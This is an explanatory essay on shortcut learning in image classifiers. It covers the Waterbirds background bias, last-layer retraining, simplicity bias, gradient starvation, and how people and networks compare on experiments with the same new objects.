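Sagawa and colleagues therefore trained for a low loss on whichever group was doing worst, instead of a low average loss. They combined this with a strong penalty on large weights, which stops a network from fitting every training picture perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was 96.6%. The method needs a background label for every training picture, so it only helps against shortcuts people already know about.

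*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds, so some of the apparent mistakes on "waterbirds on land" may be correct answers.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that gets 60% on waterbirds on land might have never learned what waterbirds look like, or it might have learned this and then given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to tell these apart. The early layers of a classifier turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, called features. The last layer only adds them up:

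$$s(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots$$

With two classes, a high $s$ can mean "waterbird" and a low $s$ can mean "landbird". Some features respond mostly to the bird and others mostly to the background, and the weights $w$ determine how much each feature affects $s$.

The team trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups, leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, so the features already contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds.

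A test with birds on plain grey backgrounds supports this. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds pictures classified at least 93.7% of each type of bird correctly, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. A network trained only on pictures where the background matched the bird still got about 94% right on grey, but only 38.4% right on the worst group of ordinary test pictures.

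However, these networks had first learned from ImageNet, which contains dozens of categories of birds, so they may have learned the relevant features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half showed something harder. When the digit on top predicted the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on pictures whose halves disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well if it showed other digits or clothes, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1.

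This complicates the idea that a shortcut saves a network some learning. The Waterbirds network, like other static networks, saves no computation in use by following the background. It had also learned the bird features, and needed only better weights in its last layer, which are easy to find. Ordinary training didn't find them because the background didn't match the bird in only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. The cars and trucks seem to be the only case where the shortcut saved the network from learning the harder feature well.

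Texture seems to lie somewhere in between. Retraining only the last layer on stylized pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that comes from training the whole network on them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer on medical data can improve results for the group on which the network does worst, but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues.

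### Hydrants in kitchens

People are also worse at recognising objects in the wrong surroundings, at least when they see them only briefly. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students line drawings of places such as streets and kitchens. Each student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds. A dot then marked one position, and the student had to say whether the named object had been there. Some drawings broke a rule of ordinary scenes, for example by showing a hydrant in a kitchen, on top of a mailbox, floating in the air or larger than a building.

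Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke at least one rule. When they did detect a rule-breaking object, they took 31 milliseconds longer. These averages cover every kind of violation, and placing an object in an unlikely scene had one of the smaller effects. Biederman's team also calculated sensitivity, which accounts for how often people say yes when the object isn't there. It was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely scene and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

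Part of the effect could be guessing, since someone who has glimpsed a kitchen may say yes to "frying pan" without having seen one. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains that the original calculation averaged false alarms for likely and unlikely objects together. When two critics, Hollingworth and Henderson, separated them in their own replication, the advantage of scenes that fit the object disappeared.

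Davenport and Mary Potter had answered this in 2004 with a task that didn't give people any object names. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs, either in fitting scenes, such as a sofa in a living room and a zebra on the African plains, or with the objects swapped. Twelve people saw each picture once, for 80 milliseconds, and typed the name of the object. They got 82% right in fitting scenes and 68% in unfitting ones. In 168 viewings of unfitting pictures, someone typed the object that belonged in the scene only once, so guessing from the scene can't explain much of the difference.

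People did best, at 91%, when there was no background, better even than with a fitting scene. An isolated object has a clear outline, so the viewer doesn't first have to separate it from everything else. But Biederman's team describes another study in which a normal scene helped slightly compared with none, if the object wasn't camouflaged.

The dispute has continued. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, mention that critics had difficulty replicating the early findings. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports the opposite effect among 300 people, who were worse at detecting changes to objects that fitted the scene and at telling such objects apart. The reason may be that the brain processes expected objects less thoroughly. This could make their details harder to notice without making the objects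 harder to name, so the results may not contradict each other.

It is also unclear which part of a scene matters to people. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, people named objects better on scenes that fit them than on scenes that didn't, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.049). Neither textures made from the scenes nor the scenes' colours had a significant effect. This is weak evidence that people need more than a scene's colour or texture to expect a particular object.

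### Comparing people with networks

Davenport and Potter's viewers were 14 points less accurate when the scene didn't fit the object, and Xiao's ImageNet-trained networks were 6 to 14 points less accurate. We can't conclude that people and networks depend equally on context, because the pictures and tasks differed and the people had only 80 milliseconds to look. Xiao's team suspects that networks depend on it more, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs. With a few seconds to look, a person would presumably recognise a zebra in a living room almost every time, but extra time would not help a standard image network.

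*Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) compares people and computer models more directly, using ten online experiments on 2,259 images from 55 categories. The experimenters varied how much of the surroundings was visible, what they contained and when they appeared. People could type any word, while the models chose from a fixed list, so it is safer to compare how their results change across conditions than to compare their accuracy. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a simulated home to control the pictures more tightly. The same mug can appear in its normal place, in mid-air, among unusual objects, at the wrong size or against plain grey, which separates several kinds of context that a pasted photograph mixes together.

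### When context is good evidence

The Waterbirds numbers also show why relying on the background isn't always a mistake. Suppose an observer knows the bird's appearance $a$ and the background $b$, and wants the odds that it is a waterbird ($W$) and not a landbird ($L$). If appearance and background are unrelated among birds of the same type, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(W \mid a,b)}{P(L \mid a,b)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(b \mid W)}{P(b \mid L)} \times \frac{P(a \mid W)}{P(a \mid L)}$$

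In the training pictures, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds (95% against 5%). Because landbirds are more common overall, the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are only about 5.7 to 1 before considering its appearance. The best answer is still "waterbird" if the bird is blurry and its appearance favours a landbird by only 3 to 1, but it is "landbird" if the bird is clear and its appearance favours a landbird by 100 to 1. Kirichenko's team found that the network roughly adds its scores for bird and background, which is equivalent to combining the odds this way on a logarithmic scale.

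When the same team retrained the last layer, the network's average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On data like the training data, the retrained network makes about three times as many mistakes as the original, so the original was benefiting from a real correlation. Its rule is a shortcut only because the designers wanted a classifier that works when the correlation is gone. Similarly, a biologist who will never move the cameras has no reason to object if a classifier recognises the site.

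Some researchers set a different limit on when a model should use the background. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats it as a flaw that models may rely on the background when evidence for the object is absent, ambiguous or contradicted. A model is wrong to report an object that is clearly absent or to override clear evidence. But when the object is ambiguous, the background may be the best evidence available, and ignoring it would usually make the answer worse.

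Sensible inference from a poor glimpse doesn't explain Davenport and Potter's human results very well. If people had been combining the scene with weak evidence about the object, many of their mistakes should have been the object that belonged there, but only one of roughly 54 was. More often they left the answer blank, gave a vague answer or named something that looked similar. An unfitting scene seems to make the object harder for people to see, whereas a network that relies on the background gives the label that fits the background.

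### Recent vision-language models

Backgrounds still affect vision-language models, despite their more varied training. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested vision-language encoders, the networks that match pictures with text, on 23,176 pictures made by moving birds between backgrounds without changing their position or size. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and the reverse move raised it in all 12.

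Any new background can change an encoder's scores a little, so the researchers also swapped one land scene for another and one water scene for another as controls. Switching between land and water changed the encoder's lead for its original answer 1.67 times as much as the controls did in an OpenAI encoder, and 1.39 times as much in SigLIP. The effect is consistent, but these ratios don't show how often the switch changes an answer, and pasting may have left artifacts.

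Chat models that accept images make a related mistake by missing objects that don't belong in a scene. In an example from *ORIC* (2025), GPT-5 found the computer mouse in an office but failed to recognise a train there. One example can't show how common this is, especially as its benchmark deliberately collects objects that are hard to recognise in their surroundings. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model.

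*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tested 30 vision-language models for the opposite mistake, reporting an object that is absent. The researchers erased every labelled example of an object from a photograph, filled the holes with plausible background and asked about the object again. A model that still reports the object is probably inferring it from the scene. The average score for reliance on context was 0.274. However, an object detector still found the "erased" object in 20 of 100 edited photographs, perhaps from leftovers such as a shadow, and without those photographs the average fell to 0.228. Models that relied more on context also tended to report more absent objects in ordinary photographs (correlation 0.89).

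## Why networks prefer the feature that is easier to learn

In the Waterbirds pictures, the background differs from the bird in size, colour, detail and how often it gives the right label, so it is hard to tell which difference leads a network to rely on the background. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), built artificial data in which they could set such differences separately, to test whether a network would follow the less reliable of two features because it was easier to extract.

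### Building the data

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: $z_s$, the potential shortcut, and $z_c$, the core feature. A program draws each number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The sign of the number is then a guess at the label, and the feature's predictivity $\rho$ is how often that guess is right:

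$$\rho_i = P(\text{sign}(z_i) = y) = \Phi(\mu_i)$$

Here $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $\mu$. The class centres are 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary at zero for a feature that is right 90% of the time, and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time.

The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, $x$, which mixes them together:

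$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Each $w$ is a random direction of length 1, and each $\alpha$ is an amplification. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input but leaves its predictivity unchanged, so it changes only availability. In a photograph, a feature might have a high amplification because it covers many pixels or has strong contrast. The team also changed availability by nesting features, which means passing a feature through one or more layers of a random network before it enters the input. Nesting preserves the information, but a classifier has to undo those layers to recover it.

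Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because it carries a little extra information. In the main experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time, barely better than the core feature alone.

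The team therefore measured each network against the best classifier. They tested both on 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and scored how closely the decisions $\hat{y}$ (+1 or −1) followed the sign of each feature:

$$R = \left|\text{mean}(\hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_s))\right| - \left|\text{mean}(\hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_c))\right|$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = R_{\text{network}} - R_{\text{optimal}}$$

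The reliance $R$ is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. A positive shortcut bias means the network relies on the shortcut more than its predictivity justifies.

### How amplification speeds up learning

A linear model shows what amplification does. It multiplies each of the 100 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so its output $f(x)$ equals $\beta_s z_s + \beta_c z_c$ for some effective weights $\beta$. Suppose the two random directions are perpendicular, as they nearly are in 100 dimensions, and the loss is half the squared gap between output and label. One step of gradient descent then changes each effective weight by

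$$\Delta\beta_i = \eta\,\alpha_i^2 \times \text{mean}\big[(y - f(x))\,z_i\big]$$

Amplifying a feature fourfold makes its effective weight grow 16 times as fast early in training. The larger input moves the model's weights four times as far, and the model then multiplies those weights by the same larger input, which adds another factor of four.

If all weights start at zero, the mean in the formula is initially $\mu_i$. A shortcut with an amplification of 4 and a predictivity of 85% starts with a growth rate of 16 × 1.04, or 16.6. A core feature with an amplification of 1 and a predictivity of 90% starts at 1.28. The shortcut initially grows about 13 times as fast, although it is the worse predictor.

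This head start does not determine the model's final weights. The weights stop changing when the mean in the formula reaches zero for both features, and that condition doesn't contain $\alpha$. In this example, the shortcut's weight first climbs towards 0.50, its best value while the core weight is near zero. The model still makes errors that the core feature could correct, so the core weight keeps growing and the shortcut's weight falls. They settle at 0.37 for the core feature and 0.15 for the shortcut, the same ratio as in the best classifier. A linear model would therefore be biased if training stopped early, but it ends up nearly unbiased if it trains for long enough.

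A nonlinear network can also remove the remaining errors by bending its decision boundary around the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Once it fits them, little error remains to make it use the core feature more. Amplifying the shortcut also spreads the examples out along the shortcut's direction and leaves them crowded together along the core feature's. A linear model can compensate exactly by putting a larger weight on the core feature, but a nonlinear network tends to give similar outputs to examples that lie close together. This explanation is informal, but it fits the results.

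### When availability overrides predictivity

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It learned from 3,200 examples. When both features were 90% accurate, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

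The team then added layers to the network and found that the bias toward the shortcut grew, using a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also made networks prefer the shortcut.

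An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, so this result shows that availability can outweigh predictivity, but not how often it does so in photographs. An experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, used a more realistic ratio. Each picture contained a circle and a square in random positions, and the two features were their colours. The larger the circle was compared with the square, the more the network relied on the circle's colour. At a size ratio of 4, it relied more on the circle's colour than the square's even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

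One reason networks rely on backgrounds may be that they usually cover more pixels than objects do. In a version of Waterbirds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each made networks rely more on the birds.

Factors other than size can also make a visual feature available. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training picture of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using the same colour and position for all pictures in a category. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified only 15.56% of normal ones correctly, compared with 94.01% for one trained on unaltered pictures. The pixel predicted the label perfectly and looked the same throughout each category, whereas cats and trucks vary from picture to picture.

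### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also argue mathematically that nonlinearity causes the bias. Training an extremely wide network with one hidden layer is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new example from the labels of the training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble it. A function called the kernel defines resemblance, and the network's design determines the kernel.

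The team calculated how much the learned function would change if they slightly rescaled one feature. A linear network's function is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplifications. A ReLU network's function is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$, amplification times distance from the boundary. If two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always has the larger product. A feature that is right 85% of the time must be amplified about 24% more than one that is right 90% of the time to outweigh it, because their distances from the boundary are 1.04 and 1.28.

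The argument shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The effects of the two features first differ at the ninth derivative, so a small rescaling would reveal almost no difference. The proof also assumes that the examples cluster tightly around their class centres, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The evidence for large biases comes from the experiments.

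Two theorems from 2026 describe similar trade-offs under other assumptions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proves that networks first acquire the features that explain more of the variance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network initially learns a misleading cue faster than the core feature if

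$$\text{strength of cue} \times (2q - 1) > \text{strength of core feature}$$

where $q$ is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If they agree 95% of the time, the cue has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. If they agree 60% of the time, it has to be five times as strong.

### Ignoring a feature that predicts perfectly

A feature can also be hard to learn because the rule that connects it to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but almost always right. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the simpler kind of rule.

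The team measured a feature's simplicity by how many cuts are needed to separate the classes. Their simplest feature needs one cut, at zero. A more complex one needs four because the classes alternate in five bands. The team trained networks on one simple feature and 49 banded ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 banded features did not change their predictions. When the team removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

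In a harsher test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the others, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes again relied on the simple feature. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right but only about 94% to 95% of new ones. They had fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, without learning the rule that would have predicted them. Here, simplicity bias reduced accuracy even on new examples just like the training data.

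The team found a similar failure with the pictures that joined a 0 or a 1 to a car or a truck. Four kinds of image network ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone. Combining several networks didn't help, because each had learned the same simple feature. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that finds networks that use the vehicles, so the failure seems to depend on how the networks are trained and not on what they can represent.

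The number of exceptions to the shortcut also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer. The core rule was to check whether two inputs differed, and a third input served as a shortcut because it usually matched the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, the core rule remains suppressed even when there is enough data to learn it on its own, and the network gets nearly every exception wrong.

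When exceptions were more common, the network in the simulations learned the core rule later in training and kept the shortcut in separate units. Similarly, the Waterbirds network's features supported good answers once researchers retrained its last layer.

Researchers can use this by adding exceptions on purpose. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer transformer to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In randomly generated problems, statements that follow tend to come with more rules and to be mentioned more often, so a network can do fairly well by counting rules and mentions. They added pairs of problems with nearly the same counts but opposite answers. On problems with a different structure, adding these pairs raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points if the model had also trained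 on step-by-step proofs. Without the proofs, the pairs made no clear difference on problems that needed no more steps than those in training. Current language models are far larger and learn from far more varied text, so it is uncertain how well these results would carry over to them.

### How one feature starves another

Cross-entropy loss gives shortcuts a further advantage. For each example, the gradient on the network's score for the correct label has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that label. If one feature raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, and the example then contributes one-fiftieth as much to learning every other feature.

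Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they studied how frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength in *Gradient Starvation*. They analysed a simplified network whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. They proved that when two features occur together in some examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

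They also demonstrated the effect with points in a plane that formed two crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this.

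This mechanism can't be the only cause of shortcut bias, because the proof is about cross-entropy and Hermann and colleagues found a bias in networks trained with squared error. They also point out that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes predictivity with availability, two properties that their own experiment separates.

If starvation is part of the problem, stopping a network from becoming too confident should help, because examples it is uncertain about keep contributing to learning. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalising large outputs in a network trained to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a network that used only the digit's shape could score at most 75%. A network got 23.7% of the test pictures right with ordinary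 training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grey pictures got 73.0%.

The network still learned colour despite the penalty, and it answered by colour when the team gave it coloured pictures with no digit. But it had also learned enough about shape to answer by shape when both were present. The result somewhat overstates how well the penalty works, because the team used the test pictures to tune it. Colour was also the better predictor in the training data, so it made sense for the ordinary network to use it.

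In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A learner can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. Learning what the arrows mean is not itself a problem, but a network that has done so makes no more errors on these positions, and it needs those errors to learn chess.

### Why simple solutions are easy to find

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Every object in one class might be a small red square at the same angle, for example. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed these properties. Networks of three different designs, including a vision transformer, almost always classified the objects by colour. With photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity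 to gender and gender to age when all three predicted the label equally well. Designers may therefore have ethical reasons to exclude a cue that networks learn easily.

To see how much of the weight space led to each cue, the team trained a network to use one cue alone, shifted its weights by a random amount, and trained it again on data where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, whereas those that had used another cue gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. The weights that lead to colour therefore seem to occupy a much larger region.

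Scimeca and colleagues propose that networks prefer easier cues because simple functions take up more of the weight space. Earlier theory suggests that if someone picked a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function would fall exponentially with the length of that function's shortest description. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the team estimated it by finding the smallest network that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training data. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest number they tried.

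This ranking matches the order in which their convolutional network preferred the cues. It matches the regions of weight space less closely, because shape needed more weights than size but had a larger region. With just four cues, this evidence is only suggestive. Gradient descent also doesn't pick weights at random, so a large region helps explain why the network prefers a cue but doesn't determine which one it prefers.

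### A cost in examples

As with texture and backgrounds, the easier feature takes fewer examples and training steps to learn, but using it doesn't reduce the amount of computation a trained network does. A designer who wanted to classify by colour alone could reduce the computation by building a smaller network. People also fail to learn some features that they can see well, though not necessarily for the same reason.

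Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put a number on this cost. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has to include the rule itself and then correct the rule's mistakes:

$$\text{total cost} = L + N D$$

Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example caused by imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per example, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and no extra bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total when there are fewer than 3,000 examples, and the core rule needs fewer when there are more.

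To estimate $L$, the team trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the excess loss on new examples until the networks had learned it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The team then predicted how much data networks would need to switch from one feature to another, again using coloured digits. Across all settings, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory implies, because networks near the switching point used both features.

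How fast networks learn each feature alone therefore predicts quite well which one they will use when both are available. Amplification and the complexity of the rule help to explain why they learn colour faster than the shape of a digit.

Simplicity bias is often useful when new data resemble the training data, because a network that ignores weak or complicated features is less likely to overfit to coincidences. Theorists originally studied the bias to explain why networks with far more weights than examples generalise as well as they do.

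This preference can also protect a network against a complicated misleading cue. In another version of the coloured digits, Marty and colleagues added a watermark that predicted the label well in training, but only for a network that had memorised many separate patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape. With more data, they memorised the watermarks and switched to that cue, which could fail in new surroundings. The more patterns there were to memorise, the more data it took before the networks switched. More data therefore helps against a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature, but it can encourage one that is more complex and predicts the training labels better.

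## The same new task given to people and to networks

When people and ImageNet-trained networks prefer different cues, the reason could be different experience or different ways of learning. An adult has looked at and handled objects for decades, while the networks have seen only labelled photographs. Experimenters can help separate these explanations by giving both the same new task and controlling how well each cue predicts the labels. A preference that only reflects past data should weaken once another cue predicts the labels better, while one that comes from a limit on what the learner can perceive or remember should persist.

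### Five new kinds of object

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort made-up objects into five categories. Each object consisted of 30 to 55 small coloured patches on a white background, arranged in one long and four short segments. Each category had its own shape, defined by how the segments were arranged. The patches varied in number, size and position from picture to picture, so that no accidental detail revealed the category.

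Each category also had a second cue, which differed between experiments. In the first experiment it was a single patch of a particular colour in a particular place. In the second it was the colour of one segment, in the third the average size of the patches, and in the fourth the colour of the whole figure.

Twenty-five people took part in each version. They saw a picture for one second, chose a category and then learned whether they were right. They did 300 of these training trials, and after every 60 they took a test on 40 new pictures without feedback. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

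The tests used four kinds of picture. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape, except on pictures that had only the second cue. The table shows what to expect from learners who use different cues.

| Test picture | Learner uses shape | Learner uses the second cue | Learner uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, in agreement | high | high | high |
| Both cues, in conflict | high | low | medium |
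| Shape only | high | low | high |
| Second cue only | low | high | high |

As a baseline, the team calculated what an ideal learner with perfect memory and no initial preferences would do. This learner counts how often each value of a feature, such as each colour, occurs in each category. It then estimates the probability of value $k$ in a category as

$$P(k \mid \text{category}) = \frac{N_k + 1}{N + K}$$

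where $N_k$ is the number of training pictures in the category that have this value, $N$ is the total number in the category, and $K$ is the number of possible values. Adding 1 to each count means that a value the learner has never seen does not get a probability of zero.

Suppose the learner has seen 60 pictures from each category, every object in category A was red, every object in B was blue, and there are five possible colours. The probability of red is then 61/65 in A and 1/65 in B, and the same arithmetic applies to shape. The learner multiplies the probabilities for shape and colour. For an object with A's shape and B's colour, the products for A and B are equal, so the learner gives each category a probability of about 49%. It learns both cues, so it can also name the category from either one alone.

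### Shape or the better predictor

When both cues were perfectly reliable, people's accuracy on pictures where the cues agreed ranged from 70% to 89% across experiments. In the patch, segment and size experiments, they did about as well when the second cue was missing or pointed to a different category. With only the second cue, they got 20% to 24% right, no better than guessing.

The main network was a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet and then on 2,000 pictures of the new objects. It learned something about shape in the same three experiments, but was much better with the second cue and followed that cue when the two conflicted. So neither people nor the network behaved like the ideal learner.

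The team then made shape less reliable. In 20% of the training pictures, the segments lay in random places and formed no recognisable shape, while the second cue was always present and right. The network now relied almost entirely on the second cue. People kept relying on shape. When they had only the patch, segment or size cue, they still scored between 18% and 24%.

They didn't have a strong incentive to look for something better, because someone who knew all five shapes and guessed on the shapeless pictures would get 84% of the training pictures right. Malhotra and colleagues found no sign that people tried out different features and picked the best. The participants seem to have kept a feature as long as it worked well enough, much as Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer.

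The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When colour was as reliable as shape, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more reliable, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape, though with groups this small the shift could be chance. Almost everyone used just one cue, even though the group averages looked as if people were using both, like the ideal learner.

To test whether a network that already favoured shape would behave more like a person, the team repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained on stylized pictures. It was better at using shape than the ordinary network, but it too switched to the second cue when that cue was more reliable. This happened even when the team froze all but the last of its 50 layers.

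The frozen network is a limited test because retraining the last layer alone can change which features a network relies on, as with Waterbirds. Freezing the other layers preserved the network's shape features but not necessarily its preference for using them. The result does show that features learned from stylized pictures still contain information about details as small as a patch.

### Cues that people saw but did not learn

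People might have missed the patch and segment cues only because shape drew their attention. Experiment 5 therefore removed shape. The segments no longer formed any consistent arrangement, and a single cue predicted the category perfectly. Four groups of ten people each trained on a different cue for 500 trials and then took a test of 75 new pictures.

| Cue | People's accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
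| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

People learned the overall colour quickly, reaching 94.4% within 100 trials. They learned patch size slowly and incompletely, and learned nothing measurable about the other two cues. The networks learned all four. Competition from shape therefore can't fully explain people's failure.

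Poor eyesight can't explain it either. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch, then at a blank screen, and then clicked on the same place in another picture. Their clicks were typically off by only a quarter of a patch's width. So they could see a single patch and remember where it was, at least when they knew which one mattered.

Experiment 6 tested whether people had trouble finding the right kind of cue. The experimenters described the cue at the start and showed two examples with it highlighted. They also showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and raised the maximum bonus from £2 to £3. People still had to learn which value of the cue went with which category. The group with the size cue again did better than chance, and the patch and segment groups again did not. Overall, the results did not differ significantly from those of Experiment 5.

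Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limited working memory is responsible. To learn the segment cue, a person could memorise all five colours in a picture, wait for another picture from the same category and rule out the colours that do not appear in both. With 20 colours in the palette, a learner with perfect memory would usually need only three or four pictures per category, by a rough calculation. But a person has to remember several colours for each of five categories while looking at other pictures. If they use shape or overall colour instead, they only have to remember one thing per category.

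The same idea could explain why people with two easy cues learned only one. Learning the second takes extra effort and adds little or nothing to the score.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody measured the participants' working memory or varied the load on it. The groups in Experiments 5 and 6 were also small, and more practice might have helped the participants. Each person saw a few hundred pictures, while the networks trained on 2,000 until their loss stopped falling. The comparison shows what people and networks had learned by the end of their own training, but not how many examples each would need to learn the same cue.

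If the explanation is right, people didn't use the cue because it was hard to learn. A person who already knew that a red segment meant the first category might find that rule easy to use, but the groups never learned it. More time per picture would then help only if it made the colours easier to remember, and tripling the time evidently wasn't enough.

### A lifetime of looking at objects

The adults in these experiments had spent their lives in a world where shape is usually a good guide to what something is, so one obvious objection is that hundreds of trials may not be enough to overturn their reliance on it. Malhotra and colleagues accept that people may acquire their shape bias early in life, and they mention research in which very young children developed a shape bias after being intensively taught new categories.

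They reply that pretraining also gave a network a shape bias, but the network lost it as soon as another cue worked better. So even if networks correctly model how people acquire the bias, they don't model why people keep it. This is a fair point about networks as models of human vision, but experience could still be the source of the human preference, because pretraining on one set of pictures is a poor substitute for what people see in childhood.

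Experience could also have taught people to ignore small coloured details, which would explain their failure in Experiment 5. That habit explains Experiment 6 less well, because the experimenters had told people which kind of detail to look for. Limited memory better explains why they still couldn't learn it. Habit and limited memory are both good explanations for the results with shape.

### One pixel against the whole object

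The one-pixel shortcut in CIFAR-10 also works when the pixel is harder to find. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, enlarged the photographs to 50,176 pixels each before adding the pixel. Its colour and position varied a little around values typical of the category, so the network couldn't rely on one exact position.

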